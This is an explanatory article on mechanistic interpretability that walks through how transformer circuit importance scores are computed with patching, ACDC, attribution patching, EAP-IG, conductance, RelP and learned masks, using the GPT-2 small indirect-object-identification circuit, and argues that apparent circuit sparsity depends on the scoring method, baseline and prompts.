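# Sparsity of transformer circuits and the dependence of component importance scores on method, baseline and prompts

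## What circuits, importance scores and sparsity are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network computes those scores. One of their main methods is circuit analysis. The researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, then alters the network's parts one at a time and measures how much the output changes. This measurement is the part's importance score. The parts that score high, with the connections between them, form a candidate circuit, a subgraph of the network that the researcher hypothesises carries out the behaviour.

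Very often a handful of parts score high and the rest score close to nothing. Whether the network itself does the job with only a handful of parts is an open question. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse or Dense?* that circuit analysis assumes it does, since the method only makes sense if a sparse subgraph can stand in for the whole network. They also connect the question to an old dispute in cognitive science over whether language runs on sparse symbolic rules or on highly distributed processing. They measured 13 language models and found mostly dense computation, but *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), which came out a few months later, reports pervasive sparsity in ten models. Part of the difficulty is that the word "sparse" covers several claims that need different evidence.

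### The transformer as a graph

For each token in the text, a transformer carries along a vector (hundreds of numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one) that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, its entry in a learned table. Each layer of the network then contributes a set of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks treat the stream in the same way: they read a linear projection of it, and they add their output back in. At the last layer the stream is therefore a plain sum,

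$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_{l}\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP block. One more matrix turns this vector into logits, the raw scores for the next token.

Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which lets them write exactly the same output as a sum of separate heads. However, components' contributions to the final logits are only approximately additive, because layer normalisation rescales the stream before every read by a factor that depends on everything in the stream.

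Because every component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can treat each term of that sum as a separate connection. This gives a directed graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Altering a node changes what all later components read from it, while altering an edge changes what only one of them reads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add a finer view that treats every complete path from input to output separately, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this view is rarely practical.

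GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this literature is based, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. If the embedding counts as a source and the logits as a destination, the graph has 11,611 edges. But each head has three inputs: queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Counting these separately gives 32,491 edges. Kervadec and colleagues go further and give each edge a separate copy for every token position, or pair of positions, that it connects. The size of a circuit that takes up "one per cent of the model" therefore depends on what is counted. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accept this dependence and use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance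 on a task. Under that definition, the circuit found depends on how one draws the graph, picks the edges and measures the recovery, and it need not be unique.

### One activation patch, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A sentence mentions two people, then mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and the model has to name the recipient. Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task.

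Neel Nanda works through a patch on this task in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* for TransformerLens, a software library he wrote for such experiments. His clean prompt opens with *After John and Mary went to the store* and breaks off after *Mary gave a bottle of milk to*, so GPT-2 small should complete it with "John". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "John", which makes "Mary" the right completion. The prompts are otherwise identical so that whatever the network does to parse English, or to predict that a name comes next, happens in both runs.

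He measures the output by the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" at the last position. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so 3.5 means that the model gives "John" about 33 times the probability of "Mary". The subtraction also cancels anything that raises or lowers both probabilities by the same factor, such as the chance that the sentence continues with "the" or "her" instead.

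The patch then takes three runs.

1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation. The logit difference is 4.276.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.738. (In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* the same sentence gets 70% for "Mary" and 4.5% for "John".)
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the one stored from the clean run. Let the network recompute everything downstream, and read off the logit difference.

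Nanda rescales the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean behaviour:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A patched logit difference of 0.77 would score 0.5. Scores on this scale run a little high. A patch that only removed the corrupted run's preference, leaving the two names with equal logits, would already score 0.39, because the corrupted run starts well below zero.

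Nanda repeats this for every layer and token position, patching the whole residual stream each time. In the early layers, only the position of the second name matters, because the prompts differ only in that token. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. He calls the computation "extremely localised". Patching the output of a single head instead of the whole stream, with the same three runs, gives an importance score for that head.

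Denoising, which Nanda uses, puts clean activations into a corrupted run. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

Noising and denoising can give different results. If a behaviour needs both of two heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing, so each head looks necessary but not sufficient. If either head is enough by itself, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising one at a time has no effect. Denoising can also fail to show where a computation happens, because a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of the clean processing before it. Restoring the residual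 stream at the last position in the last layer therefore recovers the whole behaviour without showing which earlier components produced it.

So far this concerns one place at a time. A circuit is a claim about a set, and the test for a set is faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour once the researcher has ablated everything else. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with another value in order to remove its information, and the replacement (a zero, an average, the value from a corrupted prompt) is the baseline. Patching is then one kind of ablation. With $LD_{\text{model}}$ for the full model's logit difference and $LD_{\text{circuit}}$ for the logit difference when only the circuit is intact, the measure that Wang's group used, as Miller and colleagues define it, comes to

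$$100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{model}}}$$

which is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that survives. They also lay out four ways to aim a test of a circuit:

| Prompt | Intervention | Applied to | What a good circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate | The circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore clean values | The circuit | The behaviour comes back |
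| Clean | Ablate | Everything else | The behaviour persists |
| Corrupted | Restore clean values | Everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and ablating everything else in a clean run both test whether the circuit can match the full model. But restoring the circuit's components also lets their clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

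### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues set out to explain the whole IOI behaviour in GPT-2 small, and the circuit they found became the model for a good deal of later work. The network does the task well to begin with. Across 100,000 generated sentences it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. (Averages of this kind conceal some spread: across the eight prompts in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* the difference runs from 1.72 to 5.77.)

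They searched backwards from the output using a technique they call path patching. Like ordinary patching, it replaces a head's output with the value from another prompt, but it freezes all the other heads so that the change reaches only the downstream components under study. The other prompt used the same sentence frame with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but left no correct answer. They first found that only a few heads in the last layers strongly affect the logits directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and repeated this back to the early layers. This gave them 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the example is *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*.

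| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, on the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred already |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
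| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

Evidence for these roles comes from the heads' weights and from interventions as well as from attention patterns. If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, passing any name through their weights should put that name near the top of the predictions. It does so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that reversed one or both signals. Reversing both changed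 the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name by about as much as it had favored the right one. The position signal accounted for more than twice as much of the change as the name signal.

How small is this circuit? It has 26 of 144 heads, which is 18%. The figure that Wang and colleagues give is 1.1%, because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and each head belongs to the circuit only at the positions where it does its job. Both numbers are correct. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads, so the membership was not entirely settled either.)

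The faithfulness test replaced every head-position pair outside the circuit with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence frame. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. That figure is specific to this replacement, and Miller and colleagues later found that the faithfulness score is highly sensitive to the ablation method.

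Two features of the test affect how to interpret the 87%. The first is that the experimenters left the MLP blocks, embeddings and layer normalisation intact. Knocking out any single MLP block after the first does little harm, but knocking out all of those after the first makes the model unable to do the task. The 87% is therefore the performance recovered by 26 heads plus twelve intact MLP blocks, which hold a large share of the network's parameters.

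Faithfulness also cannot detect a missing duplicate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. They therefore required completeness as well, which means that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when any set of heads is removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the most damaging set found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and kept only the clearest cases of the other types, thirteen heads by the table above. Its faithfulness was comparable to that of the full circuit, so faithfulness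 alone could not show whether the IOI circuit has thirteen heads or 26.

### Sparse, economical and distributed computation

Researchers who call a result like this sparse may have any of several things in mind, and it pays to keep them apart.

The most modest claim is that importance scores are concentrated, meaning that a few components hold most of the total. The scores come from altering one component at a time while the others run as usual, so on their own they don't show what the top few could do if the others were removed.

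That further claim is the existence of a small sufficient set, and it is what "circuit sparsity" will mean from here on: how small a share of the units is needed to reach a stated faithfulness under a stated baseline. Both conditions matter, since anyone can make a circuit smaller by settling for less faithfulness. Kervadec and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by drawing the whole curve. They take subgraphs that contain a fraction $s$ of the edges, and compare the subgraph's next-token probabilities $P_{T[s]}$ with the full model's $P_G$ over the entire vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

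$$\epsilon(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left|P_G(v) - P_{T[s]}(v)\right|, \qquad \rho = \int_0^1 \epsilon(s)\, ds$$

The error $\epsilon$ is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap. The area under the curve, $\rho$, is the measure of computation density. It is low when a few edges reproduce the output, because the error falls quickly, and high when the error persists until nearly every edge is restored. Comparing full distributions is a much stricter test than the IOI one, which uses only two names from the vocabulary.

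Localisation shows where information is in a model without showing how many components produce or use it. Nanda's patches locate the decisive information at one token position and, a few layers later, at another. But the residual stream at a position is the sum of everything that components have written there, so dozens of them may have helped build the signal.

People usually care about the claim of economical computation, which is that when nobody intervenes on the network, only a small part of it does work that bears on the answer to a given prompt. The rest is idle with respect to that behaviour, although a standard transformer still executes every component on every input. Kervadec and colleagues distinguish this nominal computation from the effective computation required to produce the prediction. They also warn that a sufficient subgraph need not be a necessary one, and they test necessity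 separately by ablating only the subgraph's edges and measuring how far the output degrades. Economical computation in this sense is separate from any saving in memory or in the compute needed to run the model. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), a study of speech encoders, treats its sparse circuits as evidence that a small subset of the original computation can explain the task, and counts reduced storage as a side effect.

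Computation is distributed when many units each contribute and no small set reproduces the behaviour. It is redundant when many units do the same thing and each is able to do it, so a few would be enough. Redundant computation is neither distributed nor economical, because a small set is sufficient but the model uses more units than it needs.

A few heads can be enough to reproduce a network's behaviour even when the network doesn't compute it economically. Suppose a network has twelve heads. On a clean prompt, each head finds the right name and writes 1 unit in its favour, and on a corrupted prompt each writes 0. The output stage adds up the units but caps the total at 3, so the full network produces a logit difference of 3 on a clean prompt. If we keep any three heads and replace the other nine with their corrupted values, the logit difference is still 3. A quarter of the heads therefore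 reproduces the behaviour perfectly, although all twelve do the complete job on every clean prompt. There are 220 such three-head circuits, all equally good. Importance scores can't pick out any of them, because each method gives every head the same score. Noising one head leaves 11 units and doesn't change the output, so every head scores zero, while denoising any one head recovers a third of the effect.

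### From a few high scores to a sparse computation

The argument from a short list of important components to a claim about how the network computes has four premises.

1. On prompts that elicit the behaviour, a few components score high and the others score near zero.
2. The scores reflect causal contribution: a component scores high because the network relies on it for the behaviour, and low because the network does not.
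3. The high scorers together suffice. With everything else ablated, the output stays close to that of the full model.
4. The remaining components are idle, in that they contribute nothing to the behaviour on these prompts.
5. Therefore the computation behind the behaviour is sparse, in the sense of economical.

Each premise needs different evidence. A researcher can check premise 1 directly from the list of scores, for one scoring method, one baseline and one set of prompts. Premise 2 links those scores to the network's normal operation, in which no activations are replaced. Faithfulness tests address premise 3. Premise 4 is about the components that a faithfulness test switches off, so it needs other evidence, such as ablating the circuit and checking whether the rest of the network can still do the task.

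The IOI study has evidence on premises 1 to 4. Few heads stand out in its path-patching sweeps, which supports premise 1. The copying tests and the reversed signals relate to premise 2, and the 87% figure relates to premise 3. The completeness tests relate to premise 4, but their results are mixed and they cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues do not go on to claim 5. They do say that the larger GPT-2 medium also has "a sparse set of heads directly influencing the logits", but this is a statement of premise 1.

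## How importance scores are computed

Whether a few components score high depends first on the scoring method, and researchers now use at least half a dozen. Nearly all of these methods estimate how much the output would change if one unit carried information from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. They differ in how many times the network has to run and in the errors they make. Some of these errors directly affect estimates of sparsity. If a method gives a score of zero to a component that affects the output, the list of important components will be too short.

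### Patching one unit at a time

The most direct method is noising, repeated for every unit in turn. With $M$ for the metric (the logit difference, for example), $x$ for a clean prompt and $x'$ for its corrupted partner, the score of a component $n$ is the average drop

$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[M(x) - M\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big)\Big]$$

where the arrow means that $n$ takes the value it had on $x'$ while everything downstream runs as usual.

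Patching the edge from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ swaps only $u$'s term in the sum that $v$ reads. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \big(i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u\big)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is a switch that is 1 for an intact edge and 0 for a patched one. Setting only one switch to 0 scores that edge, and setting every switch outside a circuit to 0 tests the circuit's faithfulness.

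Testing each unit separately takes one forward pass per unit for every pair of prompts. This is practical for the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, but testing its 32,491 edges on a thousand pairs takes more than 32 million passes. The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

Single patches also miss interactions. For example, noising gives every head a score of zero in the previous section's twelve-head network, whose output is capped at 3. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account would require patching every subset of the units, which takes $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ units (about $10^{47}$ for GPT-2 small's 156 components). Researchers treat patching scores as the ground truth for checking faster methods, but the scores are ground truth only about single replacements.

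### ACDC: removing edges for good

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, also patches one edge at a time, but it keeps earlier removals in place while testing later edges. The search starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it gives each incoming edge in turn its corrupted value and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's, usually by the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If the removal adds less than a threshold $\tau$ to the divergence, the edge stays corrupted. Otherwise the algorithm restores it. The edges that remain are the circuit.

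ACDC runs each test with its earlier removals still in place, so it can detect duplicates. In the twelve-head network, the first nine removals don't lower the output, but the tenth would pull it below 3. With a small enough threshold, the algorithm therefore keeps the last three heads it tests, and testing the heads in a different order can return a different three. The resulting small circuit is correct, but it doesn't show that 219 other sets of three heads would have done equally well.

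The threshold $\tau$ matters just as much. It limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase, so with $\tau = 0.01$ the search could remove forty edges that each add 0.009 and end up at a divergence of 0.36. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. There is no natural value for $\tau$, and a value that suits one metric or task may not suit another, so the number of edges in an ACDC circuit is partly the experimenter's choice. The search is also slow, because the number of forward passes it needs is proportional to the number of edges it tests.

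### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda's attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. A single backward pass gives the derivative of the output metric with respect to every activation in the network. Multiply that derivative by the difference between the corrupted and the clean activation, and the product estimates what the patch would have done. For edges the method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. Hanna and colleagues give its score as

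$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The loss $L$ is just $-M$, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge should hurt. All edges together cost two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate is a linear extrapolation, so it fails where the network is nonlinear. Suppose the metric is $\min(a, 1)$ for some activation $a$, and $a$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. Patching gives the true effect, $1 - 0 = 1$. The gradient is 0 at the clean value, so the estimate there is $2 \times 0 = 0$. The gradient is 1 at the corrupted value, which gives an estimate of $2 \times 1 = 2$. EAP uses the gradient at the clean value, so it would score this activation as irrelevant.

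This type of error is a concern when a score list looks sparse. A component that pushes the output well past the point where more would help on clean prompts has a gradient near zero there, so it drops off the list despite its strong effect. The method also can't use KL divergence from the clean run as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

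The problem also occurs in real networks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the EAP circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small (*The keys on the cabinet* should continue with "are" rather than "is") were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. Unlike the other scoring methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which turned out to be essential. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) add that attribution patching does badly on the residual stream, where activations are large and layer normalisation makes the linear approximation inaccurate.

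AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects for two ways in which gradients miss components. Attention weights can saturate just as $\min(a,1)$ does, so when AtP* estimates the effect of changing a query or key, it recomputes the attention weights exactly. A component can also help along one route and hurt along another, so the two gradients cancel. To reduce this cancellation, AtP* blocks the gradient at different layers in turn and combines the results.

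### Averaging gradients along a path (EAP-IG)

If the gradient at either end can mislead, one can collect gradients all the way from one end to the other. This is the idea of integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to score the inputs of a network. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the network on blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averages the gradients:

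$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $m$ is the number of steps. With $m = 1$, the formula is plain EAP. In the $\min(a,1)$ example, if $a$ moves evenly from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $a$ gives the true effect, $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In the twelve-head network, the total reaches its cap a quarter of the way along, so each head scores 0.25, whereas noising scored every head 0. The twelve scores add up to the full output of 3.

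EAP-IG takes $m$ times as much compute as EAP, but $m$ can be small. Five steps would give 0.8 instead of 1 in the first example, yet Hanna and colleagues found that faithfulness hardly changed for any $m$ above 2, and they settled on five. A cruder version, which averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

In tests on GPT-2 small with six tasks, EAP-IG circuits were about as faithful as EAP circuits or more so. Their faithfulness was higher by 0.2 or more on naming a capital's country and by much more on subject–verb agreement. But on indirect object identification, EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

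The reason EAP-IG does better is less clear than the toy example suggests. Its errors in estimating the patching scores were only slightly smaller than EAP's, and both were large. Its scores correlated better with the true scores, above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the true ranking than EAP's did. Its ranking was better only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. EAP-IG is therefore reasonable evidence about which edges rank highest, but weak evidence that the rest of the network is idle, because that claim depends on how much the remaining edges contribute.

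### Conductance (CEAP)

EAP-IG averages gradients as the input moves in even steps from corrupted to clean, but an activation deep in the network may change unevenly along that path. If it stays constant for the first half and then jumps, the gradients from the first half still get full weight in the average.

In a simple example, the activation is $a(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, the input $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and the metric is $2 \min(a, 0.5)$. The activation stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, then rises to 1. The metric rises with it until $x = 0.75$, where $a = 0.5$, and then stays at 1, so the true change in the metric is 1. The slope of the metric with respect to $a$ is 2 for the first three quarters of the input path and 0 afterwards, which averages to 1.5. Multiplying this by the total change in $a$, which is 1, gives a path-average estimate of 1.5. The estimate is too high because the average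 includes the slope over the first half of the path, where $a$ does not change.

The remedy is to weight each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, do this with an older quantity called conductance, and name their method CEAP. For one coordinate $a$ of the activation on an edge, and $K$ steps along the input path,

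$$I_{\text{IG}}(a) = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad I_{\text{Cond}}(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Integrated gradients spread the total change in $a$ evenly over the steps, while conductance uses the actual change in $a$ at each step. An edge's score is the sum over its coordinates. In the example, only the stretch where $a$ rises from 0 to 0.5 contributes to the score. The slope there is 2, so conductance gives 1 with fine enough steps.

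| Score | $\min(a,1)$, with $a$ from 0 to 2 | $2\min(a,0.5)$, with $a = \max(0, 2x-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (true effect) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean end | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted end | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the input path | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 |

Too high a score matters little if every unit's score is too high by the same factor. The trouble is that the errors can change the order. Wu and colleagues define a property, additive order preservation, for functions that are a sum of separate branches, $F(x) = \sum_b f_b(y_b(x))$. Let $\Delta f_b$ be the change in branch $b$ as the input moves from corrupted to clean. A score $I$ preserves order if, for any two branches,

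$$|\Delta f_{b_1}| > |\Delta f_{b_2}| \iff |I(y_{b_1})| > |I(y_{b_2})|$$

When the output is a plain sum of the branches, patching one branch changes it by exactly $\Delta f_b$, so the property requires the scores to rank the branches in the same order as patching does.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has this property. The proof is short: the conductance of a branch adds up the slope of $f_b$ times the movement of $y_b$ along the whole path, and that integral is simply the end value of $f_b$ minus its start value, $\Delta f_b$. Integrated gradients do not have the property. To see this, add to the example above a second branch that contributes $1.2x$. Patching ranks the new branch first, 1.2 against 1, but the path average ranks it second, 1.2 against 1.5. The counterexample in the paper works in the same way, with true changes of 2/3 and 1 and path averages of 10/9 and 1. (It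 prints the averages as 10/3 and 3, which misses a factor of 1/3 in both, so the order is still wrong in the way the proof needs.)

A transformer's residual stream is a sum of branches, but the components that read it mix the branches nonlinearly, which the theorem does not cover. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that once a faithfulness test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values, the activations no longer follow the path along which the method computed the scores. In their experiments, CEAP had no consistent advantage over EAP-IG in faithfulness, although its circuits were more stable across samples of prompts. Each step takes about the same amount of computation in both methods, but they used 200 steps for both on GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with Hanna's five.

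### Relevance patching (RelP)

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept the single backward pass and changed what flows through it. Their relevance patching, RelP, has the form of attribution patching,

$$\text{RelP}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \rho(n)$$

with the gradient replaced by a coefficient $\rho(n)$ from layer-wise relevance propagation. That technique passes the output backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs, by rules that aim to keep the total constant. In practice, a researcher implements most of the rules by treating part of a layer as a constant during the backward pass. For layer normalisation the rule freezes the rescaling factor, and for attention it freezes the attention weights. The GELU activation function multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and the rule freezes that factor.

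Replacing the slope with a fixed ratio of output to input avoids a false zero, but it doesn't guarantee an effect of the right size. For example, $\min(a, 1)$ has a slope of 0 at $a = 2$, but its output is half its input, so the rule uses a factor of 0.5. If $a$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt, the rule gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the true effect. If $a$ is 0.5 on the corrupted prompt, the rule gives $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, but the true effect is 0.5.

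Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated attribution patching and RelP estimates with true patching effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. RelP takes no more compute than EAP, but users have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and the comparison with patching covers only one, very well-studied task. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) similarly keeps the EAP formula but replaces standard backpropagation with a modified version.

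### Learned masks

The methods so far score units separately and assemble a circuit afterwards. Mask learning searches for a good set directly. Each unit gets a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its own activation with the corrupted one, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together while the network's weights stay fixed:

$$\min_{g}\; L(\text{network with gates } g) + \lambda \sum_i g_i$$

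The first term rewards good performance on the task and the second penalises open gates, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Subnetwork probing (Cao et al., 2021) and Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) both belong to this family, and Edge Pruning puts the gates on edges.

A learned mask can account for interactions because its gates change together. In the twelve-head network, it could find a sufficient set of three heads, but which three would depend on chance variation in training, much as ACDC's choice depends on the order of its visits. Arora and colleagues note that training is often unstable and sensitive to its settings, and that each new circuit size needs a new mask, whereas a single list of scores gives circuits of every size.

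The paper's own method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), is meant to remove that last drawback. It learns one score $s_i$ per unit. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$ and sets the gates to $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the constant $c_k$ makes the gates sum to $k$. It then updates the scores so that the network does well with that budget. Over many steps this yields a single ranking that should work at all sizes, with each smaller circuit nested inside the larger ones. In the paper, a sweep over sizes with the older mask methods takes about 50 times as much compute. The paper also shows that MAttr, stopped after one training step, gives in expectation a version of integrated gradients. Further steps distinguish it from a gradient score by letting each unit's score adapt to the others.

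### Scores from the size of activations

The cheapest score of all is the size of what a component writes, for instance the average length of its output vector:

$$\text{score}(n) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert n(x) \rVert\big]$$

Scoring a component by the size of its output takes one forward pass per prompt, with no corrupted prompt and no gradient. But the score doesn't account for whether the output changes between clean and corrupted prompts, or for how sensitive later components are to it. A head that writes the same large vector on both prompts gets a high score, even though patching it has no effect. A small output can also decide the answer if later components are sensitive to its direction. Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) is a more careful related method that scores an edge by its share of the sum it feeds into. This share still doesn't measure the edge's effect on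 the answer, because a term can account for most of a vector without affecting the choice between two names.

### From scores to a circuit

A list of scores is not yet a circuit. Several more decisions come in between, and papers often mention them only in an appendix.

Most studies first average each unit's score over all prompts. For gradient methods, this is the same as scoring the average metric directly. Averaging can hide a unit's effect, since scores of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half average to zero. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, avoid this by taking the top $K$ per cent of units on each prompt separately, then keeping those that appear in at least $P$ per cent of these per-prompt circuits. With $K = 10$ and $P = 50$, a unit belongs to the task's circuit if it ranks in the top tenth on at least half of the prompts.

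A researcher then has to decide how to rank components with negative scores. The negative name mover heads of the IOI circuit lower the logit difference, so a ranking by signed score puts them last and leaves them out of the circuit. The resulting circuit may well perform the task better than the full model. Hanna and colleagues prefer to rank by absolute score, which keeps such heads, because they want to explain what the model does, including the components that reduce its performance.

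The next step is to choose a cut-off, either a fixed number of units or a minimum score. When the units are edges, the $n$ best may not connect to one another, and an edge whose source receives nothing from inside the circuit carries only corrupted information. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit starting from the logits, adding at each step the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already included. They then prune every component that still has no input or no output within the circuit.

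Pruning can greatly change a circuit's size. On subject–verb agreement, it left nothing of EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits because so many of their heads had no inputs. With 1,000 edges requested, pruning left 807 in EAP's circuit and 916 in EAP-IG's. A reported size of "1,000 edges" may therefore mean the number requested or the number left after pruning.

### How far the methods agree

If the methods all measured the same causal contribution reasonably well, they should rank components similarly. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks and five models of between two and four billion parameters. On the same prompt, the two methods' component scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation.

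At the settings just described, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 for individual neurons. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.23 means sharing a little over a third of their members. That is well above chance, since two random selections of a tenth of the components would overlap at about 0.05. But changing the method altered the component circuits more than changing the task did, since Li and Subramani found an overlap of 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

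Much of the disagreement seems to concern MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%), and across models EAP-IG selected more from early layers than RelP did. Arora and colleagues also identify MLPs as the main source of disagreement between MAttr's rankings and those of the gradient methods. This is consistent with attribution patching's problems with MLP outputs, but low agreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, or whether both are.

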